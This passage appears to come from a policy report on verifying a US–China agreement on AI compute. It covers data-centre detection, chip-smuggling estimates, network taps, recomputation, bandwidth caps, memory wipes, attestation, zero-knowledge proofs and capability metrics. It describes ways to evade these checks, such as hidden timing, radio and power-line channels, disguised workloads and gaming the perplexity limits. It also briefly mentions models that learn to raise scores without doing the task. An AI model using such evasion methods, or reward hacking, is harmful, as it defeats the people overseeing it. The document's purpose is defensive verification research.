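| Interviews | Accounts that contradict the records | Faulty memory, nervous staff | Sites of any size whose staff inspectors never meet |
| Whistleblowers | Secret sites of any size | Grudges, rumours | Small sites with few, closely watched staff |
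| Intelligence | Plans, orders, communications | Old or planted information | Mostly small sites, and those no agency is watching |

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how analysts find data centres from public sources. They look in satellite images for cooling units outside a building, rows of backup generators and a substation nearby. They use the number and size of the cooling fans to estimate how much heat the equipment can remove, then how much power the computers use, and then how many chips there are. Epoch expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. It once estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, far too much for a building of that size, because it had mistaken one type of cooling unit for another.

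On 3 December 2026 Epoch estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing power, with a range of 30% to 79%. The database misses many sites below 100 megawatts, which is enough to power about 70,000 H100s. Amazon's standard buildings are also hard to measure because they can house tens of thousands of chips without obvious cooling equipment outside. Intelligence agencies have better images and can probably find smaller sites. But Epoch often starts from a company announcement, a news story or a local permit, which a secret site would not have, so its coverage is a poor guide to how many hidden sites the same methods would find.

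Epoch AI's November 2026 study of Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows how the method works in China. According to Epoch's *Huawei Horinger*, builders began clearing the land in October 2023 and the first building was running by June 2025, so satellites gave about 20 months' warning. Analysts inferred that buildings were in use from small signs, such as water vapour above a cooling tower and the coloured blur of moving fans. They excluded one zone of nearly identical buildings as unlikely to hold powerful AI chips because it has few cooling towers.

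Cottier and Bye estimate that four buildings could supply 286 megawatts to their computers. Three were running by August, with an estimated capacity equivalent to 81,000 H100s (90% range 36,000 to 141,000). That is about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

As in the Ohio example, the images don't show which chips are inside, so Epoch assumed that Huawei filled the buildings with its own chips about four months after the chips were sold. Epoch estimates that the three buildings use about 170 megawatts. At roughly 1.7 kilowatts per chip, including the server, that could power about 100,000 Nvidia B200s, equivalent to 250,000 H100s. This is three times Epoch's estimate and well above its upper bound. Nothing suggests that Huawei used B200s there, but the same uncertainty would apply to any building whose owner and suppliers were unknown.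 Horinger was also publicly known, since officials held a ceremony when construction began, so the study tests how well outsiders can measure a known site but not whether they can find a hidden one.

Electricity data can also show that chips are not at their declared location. Grunewald describes a Bangkok firm that reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of Super Micro servers. The servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts, while Thailand's data centres have only a few hundred megawatts in total. Checking the buyer's electricity supply before delivery would have immediately raised doubts about whether the servers were going there.

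Public procurement and trade records reveal much less. The American non-profit C4ADS searched them for its report *Covert Compute* and found 50 diverted shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million. It also found 56 chips that Chinese universities and institutes had bought for $1.7 million, as Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China* reports. Together these are worth about half a percent of the $3 billion that the Malaysian trade figures suggest. Trade records can also make normal shipments look suspicious. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* points out that Vietnam has chip-testing plants, so a shipment there from Taiwan may be routine.

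People can reveal sites that leave no trace in images or records. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective, including for checking claims about chip production. A large secret cluster needs electricians and network engineers as well as researchers. If 200 people know about it, and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year is 87%. If secrecy laws and fear cut each person's chance to 0.1%, it falls to 18%. Both governments punish leaks of state secrets, so 18% may be the better estimate for a military site. The parties could raise this chance by agreeing to let their citizens legally report undeclared chips to a joint body. Interviews would help most at declared sites, where inspectors could ask technicians separately about recent deliveries and removals and compare their answers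 with the inventory.

Intelligence can reveal what the other methods miss, but a government often can't show its evidence without exposing the source. Intelligence can also be wrong. In the late 1990s American officials suspected that North Korea was building a secret nuclear plant underground at Kumchang-ri, but a team that visited in 1999 found empty tunnels. Scher and colleagues include short-notice visits, called challenge inspections, in their draft treaty, alongside intelligence and power monitoring. These inspections let a government test a suspicion without revealing where it came from, and give the suspected government a chance to show that it is unfounded.

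### How many chips smugglers have moved

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total AI computing power. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch estimated chip smuggling to China in two ways. On the export side, it listed alleged cases that add up to about 280,000 H100-equivalents, most of them from the Super Micro and Megaspeed cases. It lowered this total to account for doubtful allegations, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling, and got about 530,000. On the Chinese side, it multiplied the estimated number of grey-market sellers by their likely sales and got about 700,000.

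Estimates of total chip smuggling depend heavily on the share that investigators detect. If the known cases brought chips equivalent to 150,000 H100s into China, the total would be about 190,000 at a detection rate of 80%, 600,000 at 25% (Epoch's central assumption), and 1.5 million at 10%. Epoch based its assumption partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and nobody knows whether chip smuggling is detected at similar rates.

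Even in the best-documented case, that of Super Micro, the value of the servers that reached China is uncertain. Prosecutors say an intermediary bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers, but they specifically allege that at least $510 million worth went to China, within a few weeks in spring 2025. Epoch assumed the true amount was between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion.

Three other estimates come from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the newsletter ChinaTalk and the research firm SemiAnalysis.

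| Estimate | Period | Smuggled into China | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000–800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000–1.6 million |
| SemiAnalysis | Up to November 2026 | Over 1.5 gigawatts of chips | None published |

The first three agree partly because they share a method. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch's estimate of the Chinese market follows the CNAS approach. The SemiAnalysis figure of 1.5 gigawatts is hard to compare with them because it is in units of power. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converts it to 1.5 million B200s or 2.1 million H200s, assuming it covers the chips alone. If it also includes servers and cooling, it could represent as few as 1.1 million H100s. Other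 conversions give up to about 3.8 million H100-equivalents.

Some of the evidence exists only because the trade inside China is fairly open. Selling these chips is legal there, and CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for them on three online marketplaces. The listings implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS calls the data patchy and probably unreliable. If an agreement made holding unregistered chips an offence, sellers would stop advertising them, so American analysts should collect this evidence before registration starts.

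Chinese owners are the best source, but they will not declare smuggled chips if American prosecutors can use the serial numbers to pursue their suppliers. Washington would probably have to promise not to use the baseline in criminal cases and not to confiscate chips that owners register by a fixed date. Members of Congress who have spent the autumn tightening export controls would see that as a reward for smuggling.

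## Checking what declared chips are doing

An inventory shows how many chips a country has and where they are, but the same chips can run a chatbot for customers one day and train a new model the next. Inspectors also need evidence of what the chips are doing, and the kind of evidence depends on the claim they are checking.

In the invented Ohio example, Company C assigns 40,000 of its 50,000 chips to the declared training run. The United States tells China that the other 10,000 chips run only inference, and only with one finished model, M. At 40% of their top speed, those chips could perform 6.2 × 10^25 operations during the 90 days of the run. If the claim were false, Company C could use them to train an unreported second model far above the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations.

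The claim is true only if M produced the answers that the company attributes to it and the chips did nothing else. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also distinguishes confirming declared work from ruling out undeclared work. Most methods are much better at one than the other.

### Network taps and recomputation

In *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, Naci Cankaya of MIRI proposes recording all the traffic that enters or leaves a group of chips and later re-running a random sample of the work. In the Ohio hall, it would go like this:

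1. Engineers divide the 10,000 chips into 20 guarded groups of 500. Only a few cables connect each group to the outside, and each cable has a network tap, a device that copies the passing traffic.
2. The tap turns each batch of traffic into a hash, a simple form of cryptographic commitment. Both governments receive the hashes.
3. The company stores the traffic itself, with a list of which part belongs to which job.
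4. Weeks later, China picks some hashes at random. The company brings the matching traffic into a secure room at the site, along with M and the settings it used.
5. Computers in the room confirm that the traffic matches the hashes. They then run M on the same questions and compare the answers.
6. Only the verdict leaves the room. If everything matches, China simply gets back the hashes it asked about. Otherwise it learns which ones are suspicious.

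Both governments hold the hashes before anyone picks a sample, and neither should control the choice. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) suggests a coin-flip protocol. In a simple version, each side commits to a secret number, both reveal their numbers, and the sum determines the sample.

Neither government would trust the other's chips in the taps or the computers in the room, so Cankaya wants each side to bring its own. A glass splitter sends the company a copy of everything China's tap transmits, so the company can calculate the same hashes and confirm that the tap sent nothing else. The room holds at least three separate sets of computers, one trusted by each side and one by a third party, and no verdict leaves until they all agree. Both sides have to trust only simple parts, such as the splitters and one-way optical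 links, which they can examine under a microscope.

The heavy recomputation can run on ordinary, untrusted AI chips. A small trusted computer gives these chips the question but not the company's recorded answer, so a tampered chip cannot copy it.

Recomputation works only if running the same question twice gives the same answer, which often doesn't happen on AI chips. The chips round after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two fours first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and the rest of the answer then diverges.

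To deal with this, the company would record the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how it spread the model over the chips, and how many requests it processed together. Only the last of these changes from moment to moment. Cankaya has exactly reproduced the results of a small model, Qwen3 4B, by simulating the order of additions in software. The simulation is a proof of concept and isn't optimised for speed.

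A failed check can mean several things. If the company can't produce traffic that matches a hash, it has failed outright. If the re-run gives a different answer, the company may have lied about the job, or an equipment error may have caused the difference. If the three sets of computers disagree, the room releases nothing, and both sides have to find out why. A deliberate failure can also leak one bit of secret information, so Cankaya wants the two sides to agree in advance how many failures they will tolerate.

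Inspectors also need to know how often honest work fails a check. If one honest re-run in 10,000 fails, 600 checks a month will cause at least one false alarm in about 6% of months. If one in 1,000 fails, that rises to about 45%, and inspectors would soon stop taking alarms seriously.

### How many re-runs are enough

The sampling formula for chip inventories also works here if it accounts for re-runs that miss a false segment of the record, for example because a cheater has kept the difference within the tolerated error. If re-runs catch only half of the false segments, each check is half as likely to find one, so inspectors need about twice as many checks as they would for an inventory to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

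| Share of segments that are false | Checks needed if re-runs catch half |
|---|---|
| 5% | 119 |
| 1% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 5,990 |

About 600 clean checks would therefore indicate that less than 1% of the declared work was false. For the Ohio hall over 90 days, 1% is about 6 × 10^23 operations, which is below the 10^24 threshold at which the two countries would have to report a training run. As with chips, the number of checks doesn't grow with the size of the record, so the method takes relatively little work at large sites.

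However, the segments have to represent similar amounts of computing. If the company could record a week-long job as one segment and a customer's question as another, inspectors would be equally likely to pick either and would probably miss the job. They should therefore make each segment's chance of being picked proportional to the computing it used.

### What the taps miss

Re-running the recorded traffic can't reveal work whose results leave by another route. A cheater might hide data in the timing of ordinary messages, or send it out by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya and colleagues have designed a gateway that removes hidden signals from the tapped cables, and they estimate that a demonstration device would take a small team of engineers a few months to build. Radio and power lines need separate defences, such as jamming and filters, and guards have to make sure nobody carries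 out a disk.

Cankaya thinks engineers can realistically keep hidden channels below a few kilobits per second, but not eliminate them. That would be enough to protect large files. At one kilobit per second, smuggling out a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years, and even a one-gigabyte file would take three months. The secure room needs much stricter protection, because China's own computers handle M's weights there and even a few leaked bits could matter. The room might be as small as three server racks, so guarding it closely is practical.

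Network taps already have commercial uses. Deutsche Börse, for example, has 60 devices that copy and timestamp traffic on its Frankfurt exchange. The system overview sets a target of installing the equipment within weeks or months, for less than 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware and ideally less than 1%. These are design requirements, since nobody has yet built the whole system.

Checking a declared training run is harder because all its chips exchange data constantly. Engineers would have to put the whole cluster inside one guarded boundary or tap internal cables that carry far more traffic. Inspectors could still re-run randomly chosen training steps, but each re-run would need the weights and data from that step.

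### Bandwidth limits

Training needs far more communication between chips than inference does, so Scher and Thiergart would let very little data in or out of each group of 128 chips. A device that caps the traffic on each cable could have the same effect without reading the traffic.

Suppose the company secretly wants to train a model with 500 billion weights across the 20 groups. At two bytes per weight, each update the groups exchange is one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A standard high-speed cable between server racks carries about 400 gigabits per second and would move the update in 20 seconds. A link capped at one gigabit per second would take about two hours and 13 minutes. In a run with 10,000 updates, the transfers alone would take two and a half years.

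Text needs far less bandwidth. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimates that Google processed about 480 trillion tokens (pieces of words) a month on roughly 3 million H100-equivalents in late 2025. At that rate, one of the Ohio groups, which equals 1,000 H100s, would handle about 61,000 tokens per second, or about 2 megabits per second at four bytes per token. A cap of 10 megabits per second would leave room for busy hours and make the one-terabyte transfer take more than nine days.

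Training methods that need less communication weaken these limits. Developers can compress each update and let groups train separately for a long time before combining the results. If the company made its updates a hundred times smaller and a hundred times less frequent, the two and a half years on the one-gigabit link would shrink to a little over two hours, and the transfers would take nine days under the 10-megabit cap. The same essay cites experiments that achieved reductions at least this large with little loss of quality.

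Reinforcement learning, the kind of training that relies on large numbers of trial answers, causes a different problem. Most of the computing goes into generating the answers, which is inference and needs little communication. A developer could generate them on declared chips and do the rest of the training at a hidden site. The essay concludes that current prototypes would hardly slow such a developer. It gives three improvements, any one of which would probably make training impractical with today's algorithms:

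- Inspectors account for more than 95% of the chips' computing or memory.
- They erase the chips' memory every few minutes.
- They reduce the share of output that re-runs can't explain to less than 0.01%, from about 1% in the prototypes the essay considers.

The author expects developers to need at least a year to find a way around these measures, or less if AI systems do much of the research.

A bandwidth cap is still one of the easiest checks to introduce. According to the essay, governments could install limiters securely within a year, and disconnecting the fast cables between racks would be even simpler. A cap also reveals almost nothing, because the device only measures how much data passes. But it restricts how the owner can use the chips, so in an early agreement that sets no limits, it would suit only halls that a company has volunteered as inference-only.

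### Power readings and unexplained capacity

Inspectors can check whether the chips did anything else by comparing the declared work with the hall's capacity. They re-run a sample of requests, measure the chip time each takes, and scale the result up to the whole record. If M's answers account for 95% of the available time, the remaining 5% could hide 3.1 × 10^24 operations over the 90 days. If they account for only 60%, the rest could hide 2.5 × 10^25, enough for a training run above the EU's threshold.

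An honest company might well be able to account for only 60% of its chips' capacity, because it keeps spare chips for busy hours. To account for the rest, it would have to either let inspectors seal the idle chips or keep those chips busy with work that inspectors can check.

Power meters help inspectors because a busy chip uses far more electricity than an idle one. If the hall drew its full 20 megawatts every night while M had few customers, inspectors would want an explanation. Readings over time can help them distinguish training from inference. The researchers Hausenloy and Li built an AI inspector, described in the system overview, that classifies a job and estimates the model's size from data such as power, memory use and temperature.

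This evidence is coarse, so it reveals less about the work being done. For that reason, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a meeting of more than 100 researchers organised by FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, describes sensors as useful where governments fear leaks most. Researchers at the meeting presented initial results on classifying jobs from the power use of AI chips without exposing secrets.

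The readings are also easier to manipulate. A company could run useless calculations to make one kind of work look like another. It could also claim that M runs less efficiently than it really does, and use the spare power for a hidden job. Baker and colleagues therefore list two research tasks: estimating how efficiently a given job should run on given hardware, and detecting code or data designed to make a partial re-run give a misleading result. Engineers can add sensors to existing sites, but the sensors need tamper-proof enclosures so that the owner can't alter the readings.

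### Memory wipes

A hidden training run has to store its partly trained model somewhere. Inspectors could erase it by making the company fill every chip's memory with incompressible random data, then asking for randomly chosen pieces. A chip that had kept something else in its memory would lack some of the pieces and take measurably longer to fetch or recalculate them. The company would then reload M from an approved copy.

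The wipe has to be nearly complete. A rack of 100 chips with 192 gigabytes each holds 19,200 gigabytes, so a hidden one-gigabyte model would take up only 0.005% of that space. By the sampling formula, inspectors would need to send about 57,500 random requests for a 95% chance of hitting a missing piece. A computer can send that many quickly, but the chips may also contain small memories that only the manufacturer knows about.

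Cankaya estimates that filling a whole group's main memory takes tens of minutes and filling its built-in disks takes hours. One 30-minute wipe a week would take up about 0.3% of the group's time. But the essay on slowing training calls for a wipe every few minutes, which is impossible if each one takes tens of minutes. Weekly wipes would still erase a hidden run's progress unless the developer could copy it out first, so they would work best alongside taps and bandwidth caps.

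Amodo, a British hardware engineering firm, has published initial tests of memory wipes, which the system overview describes as early-stage work. Nobody has yet shown that response times over a network can distinguish data in one server's memory from data in the server next to it. If they can't, a cheater could keep the random data on one server and use it to answer for another.

### Statements signed by the chips

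Before a job starts, some modern chips can measure the software they have loaded and sign the result with a built-in secret key. Cloud companies already use this process, called attestation, to convince customers that nobody has tampered with their programs. In the Ohio hall, each chip could sign a statement that it had loaded only the approved inference software and M.

Baker and colleagues think that on-chip features could ultimately leave the smallest margin of error and give inspectors the most complete view of what chips do. That would require everyone to trust the chips, but the chip's maker controls the design and usually the keys. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) points out that attestation moves the trust to the vendor and depends on the vendor's keys, internal software and protection against leaks.

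That is a serious obstacle between the United States and China. The Ohio chips probably come from an American company, and Beijing would have to assume that Washington could order the company to sign false statements. Washington would have the same doubt about Huawei chips at Horinger. If Nvidia chips in China signed the statements, American officials might believe the signatures, but Chinese officials would suspect the chips of reporting more than they should, as the Chinese regulator did with the H20 in 2025. The owner might also extract the key, as with location checks.

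Inspecting the chips wouldn't rule out tampering. Researchers have shown how to hide a weakness in a chip by changing the chemical make-up of its transistors, without adding a part or altering the layout. Such a change is nearly impossible to find, even with an electron microscope. According to the system overview, nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

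According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, current versions also offer little protection against sophisticated physical attacks and are generally unsuitable for training or serving the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes.

Chips with openly published designs might eventually be trusted more. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang estimate that chips built for verification would take six to ten years, including testing and installation. Scher and Thiergart estimated two to five years for new secure chips. The longer estimate makes the rival method that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose look better, but even two years would be too long for a first agreement.

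Attestation is more useful within each country. The US government could require American companies to keep attested records of their own large jobs, and a company could use its records to check that an intruder or employee hadn't replaced a model.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

Company C could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that M produced an answer without revealing M to anyone or having it re-run in a shared room. The company would first publish a commitment to M's weights, then calculate a proof for each chosen answer. Anyone with the commitment, the question and the answer could check the proof on an ordinary computer.

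These proofs used to be far too slow for large models. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic released a much faster prototype, FlashProve, which its Frontier Red Team built with researchers from EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) mentions checking compliance with rules on pacing AI as a possible use. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* gives the main results.

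| Item | FlashProve result |
|---|---|
| Model tested | Llama 4 Maverick, with 400 billion weights, of which about 17 billion are active for each token |
| Size of one proof | 18.78 megabytes for a request of 1,024 tokens |
| Time to check it | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, 21 seconds on one |
| Speed of proving | About 110 tokens per second on one H100 |
| Preparation | 39 minutes per model, enough for about 16 million requests |
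| Overhead | About 72 times the GPU time of ordinary processing, and 94 times at the heaviest load |

An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). At FlashProve's speed, proving 1,000 tokens takes about nine seconds of GPU time.

Proving every answer would be impractical at an overhead of 70 to 95 times, but inspectors need only a sample. A false answer should almost never pass a proof check, so 300 proofs would be as effective as 600 unreliable re-runs. At FlashProve's speed, proving 300 requests of 1,024 tokens would take one H100 about 47 minutes. The proofs would fill 5.6 gigabytes, and one computer could check them in under an hour and a half. Frontier models and real conversations are larger, but even a hundred times more computation would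 be negligible compared with the capacity of 10,000 chips.

FlashProve can't yet check the Ohio claim, for several reasons:

- It handles at most 1,024 tokens, roughly 750 words, and only mixture-of-experts models, which use part of their network for each token.
- It proves a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers and always picks the most likely token, while companies normally serve models with rounded decimals and some randomness.
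- By default it proves only one token of each request. An optional setting covers a whole reply but accepts some deviations.
- It hides the weights but reveals the model's architecture, and the time a proof takes might leak information about the weights.

Ordinary inference and the whole-number version can diverge quickly. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that Anthropic compared 192 stored replies from ordinary inference with the whole-number model's preferred tokens, and none matched at every position. An honest company would therefore fail an exact check unless it served the whole-number version to its customers.

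Two rival designs deal with this differently. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) defines a whole-number model that a company could serve. It proves complete replies, including random choices, in contexts of up to 16,384 tokens, using 41 to 50 times the compute of inference. The whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B gave the highest probability to the same token as the original at 86.3% of positions, and similar versions of two other models scored less than two points lower than the originals on standard tests. But Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs would expose a closed model's weights, and recommends the system for models whose weights are already public.

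Song leaves normal serving unchanged and proves that randomly chosen parts of the calculation fall within the expected rounding error. Under the default settings, a provider can skip just under half of the computing on every answer without being caught. That might be acceptable to a customer checking whether a cheaper model has replaced the advertised one, but under a treaty it would leave nearly half of a hall's computing unexplained. Tightening the tolerance requires more proofs.

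Song also explains that in any system of this kind, a proof shows that the company has a valid calculation, but not which chips performed it. Company C could secretly train a model in Ohio and produce all 300 proofs in another building. Proofs could therefore replace the secure room, but not the taps or the accounting. Cankaya treats proofs as a backup plan for the room, to adopt once they mature.

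Proofs of training are further behind. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a prototype, but its benchmarks use artificial numbers instead of real training data. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose combining taps, stored intermediate results and proofs of randomly chosen steps. They estimate that a proof of concept would take about 36 months and add 2–10% to the cost of a run. Most of the added cost comes from making the calculations exactly repeatable. The design doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning or runs spread over several data centres, which include many of the runs a treaty would most need to check.

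### Combining layers, and the first pilots

Baker and colleagues suggest six layers of verification, each of which should give meaningful evidence by itself:

1. security features built into AI chips
2. network taps
3. power meters and other physical sensors
4. programmes for whistleblowers
5. interviews with staff
6. national intelligence

The first three depend on technology, and Baker and colleagues expect cheaters to be able to get around them until research and infrastructure improve substantially. The other three need little new technology, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. The study draws on existing literature and 18 expert interviews. Its proposals still need testing, and it doesn't measure how often any layer would catch a cheater.

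The number of layers matters less than whether they fail independently. If each of the six had a 40% chance of catching a violation and all were independent, the chance that at least one would catch it would be 95%. But taps and sensors would both need a secure cluster to analyse their data, so a flaw there could disable both. A government that frightened its engineers into silence would weaken both whistleblowing and interviews. If each of these pairs always succeeded or failed together, there would be only four independent chances, and the figure would fall to 87%.

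Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI* describes two pilots that are testing parts of the system. Amodo is building a recomputation system on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. It uses network taps and DiFR, a method for judging whether a re-run is close enough to the original when the two don't match exactly. The firm is also working on hashing network traffic, analysing power use and wiping memory.

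Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a testbed with racks of H100 servers inside a research cluster. A government-funded red team tries to defeat the checks there. The team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including failures, so its findings are better evidence than a company's tests of its own product. Amodo's account describes both set-ups but gives no detection rates.

Both pilots are far smaller than a commercial site. A rack of about 100 chips can show whether the taps record everything and how often an honest re-run fails, but not what happens when 10,000 chips serve millions of customers and technicians replace parts every day.

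### Methods for a first agreement

Companies have less reason to cheat before a cap exists, so an early agreement could start with tools that a determined state might defeat. Those tools would need to be cheap, reveal little sensitive information and leave records that are useful later.

| Method | Readiness in late 2026 | Change to an existing site | What the other side could learn | Use in a first agreement |
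|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power meters | Meters exist; interpreting them needs research | Small | How busy the site is | All large sites |
| Taps that record hashes | Parts exist; pilots under way | Moderate; few outside cables, guarded groups | Volume and timing of traffic, unless masked | A few inference halls |
| Recomputation in a secure room | Prototypes | A guarded room | Weights and customer data, if the room leaks | Joint trials |
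| Bandwidth caps | Could be secure within a year | Small to moderate | Almost nothing | Volunteered inference halls |
| Memory wipes | First tests | Access to every server; some lost time | Little | Joint trials |
| Attestation | On sale, but weak against states | None on chips that support it | Software and model identity | Each country's own checks on its companies |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Research prototypes | Extra computing | Model architecture | Joint research |

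The hashes are worth collecting early because inspectors can recheck old records with better software. A company that cheated in 2027 would have to guess which tricks analysts could detect in 2030. It would also have to store the traffic that the hashes were computed from. At the rate estimated for Google, the text entering and leaving the Ohio hall would be about 150 terabytes a year, which fits on fewer than ten large hard drives. The hall's other traffic might be up to a hundred times larger and need several hundred drives, which would still cost little compared with the chips.

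Recomputation exposes the most valuable secrets, but the two countries could practise it without risking any. Companies in both have published the weights of capable models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Alibaba's Qwen series. Each government could set aside a small hall that serves one of these models, install the other side's taps and build a secure room. If the hall processed only invented requests, a leak from the room would expose only those requests and a model that anyone can already download. The trial would be similar in purpose to the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988.

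Red teams from both countries could then try to run undeclared work in the halls without the other side noticing. The share of attempts inspectors caught would replace the assumption that re-runs detect half of false segments, and negotiators could use it to work out how many checks a real limit would need.

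## Measuring models and the speed of AI research

Two countries could account for every chip and every declared job and still not know how capable the resulting models were or how soon better ones would follow. On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* ("Anthropic responds to OpenAI's 'AI speed limit' proposal"). A cap of 10^26 operations would have let Anthropic train most of them. The declared run in the Ohio example, at 2.5 × 10^26 operations, would be larger than most of the runs that produced them.

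### What a count of operations misses

Developers keep finding more efficient algorithms, which steadily weaken a fixed threshold, but they also make large gains after pretraining, the main run in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection. Between January and October 2025, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, rose from about 5% to about 25%. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, attribute this and similar gains largely to better reasoning methods rather than larger training runs.

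AI models also speed up AI research. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic this autumn and concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. Even perfect records of Anthropic's training compute would therefore not have revealed the change to an inspector.

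### Perplexity

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November, the company's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed a measure that developers could share and eventually use for limits. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. Testers run it on text it did not see in training, note the probability it gave each token that actually came next, and average the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities. This average is the log-perplexity, or pretraining loss, and lower is better. If a model gave the right tokens probabilities of 50%, 80% and 10%, the three values would be 0.69, 0.22 and 2.30, and the log-perplexity would be 1.07.

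The third column below assumes natural logarithms and converts each value back into a typical (geometric average) probability.

| OpenAI base model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What the company observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Model behind the 2026 mathematics results | 0.76 | 47% | Solutions to open problems |
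| Expected later | 0.68–0.70 | About 50% | Unknown |

Pachocki wants developers to agree not to go below a set value until they reach a specific safety milestone, such as a better way of monitoring models than reading their written reasoning. The measure is useful for a monitoring agreement because a developer can take it during pretraining, months before release. It also reveals how good a model is without revealing how the developer achieved that.

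Comparing models from different developers is harder because developers split text into tokens differently, which alone changes the score. Suppose two models predict a 4,000-byte file equally well, each with a total loss of 800 nats. If one developer's software splits the file into 1,000 tokens and the other's into 800, the models score 0.80 and 1.00, a bigger gap than the one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Dividing by bytes instead gives both models the same score, 0.29 bits per byte. Mowshowitz recounts that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft suggested that unit when he reported a log-perplexity of 0.819 for the company's MAI-2 Base model. Suleyman's figure is directly comparable with OpenAI's only because Microsoft uses the same tokens and OpenAI let it use the same test text.

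The test text is a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. No American company would give such a file to China, and a developer that had it could train on it. The two countries could instead write new test text in both languages and keep it sealed until test day. To compare scores across years, they would have to run older models on the new text too, so developers would need to keep the old weights.

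The more serious weakness is that perplexity doesn't measure what happens after pretraining. Kaplan compared the published losses with scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of finished models.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

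A limit on pretraining loss would have blocked GPT-4.5 before it blocked o3, which is more capable. Kaplan also warned that developers would learn to game the measure. If the test text were code, for instance, a developer could leave most code out of pretraining and teach it afterwards. A cap on pretraining alone could also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed exercises can teach a model to raise its score without doing the task.

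Pachocki concedes that perplexity leaves out gains made after pretraining. He also notes that no model can predict text perfectly, and nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach. Near that minimum, a small drop in loss may mean a large jump in ability, so negotiators couldn't set limits at even intervals.

### Tests of finished models

Capability tests measure what a model can do after all its training. METR's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with 50% reliability. It rose from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 3 hours for GPT-5. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was 12 hours, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR had too few failures to determine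 the upper limit of its ability.

The Epoch Capabilities Index handles this problem better because testers can add harder tests without starting again. According to hugobowne's notes, *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, it uses item response theory, which places models and tests on one scale. In the simplest form of the theory, a model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly, and the chance rises with the model's ability. This lets testers compare two models that took different tests, as long as other models link the tests.

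Both measures rely on tasks that are self-contained and easy to mark, and much real work is neither. The measures also don't show why their growth rate changes. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast from April 2024 as in the two years before, and linked this to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. A government that saw only the faster growth could not tell whether AI was now doing the research.

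### Anthropic's three measures

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that companies regularly publish how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well they oversee their AI agents, and how they divide their compute.

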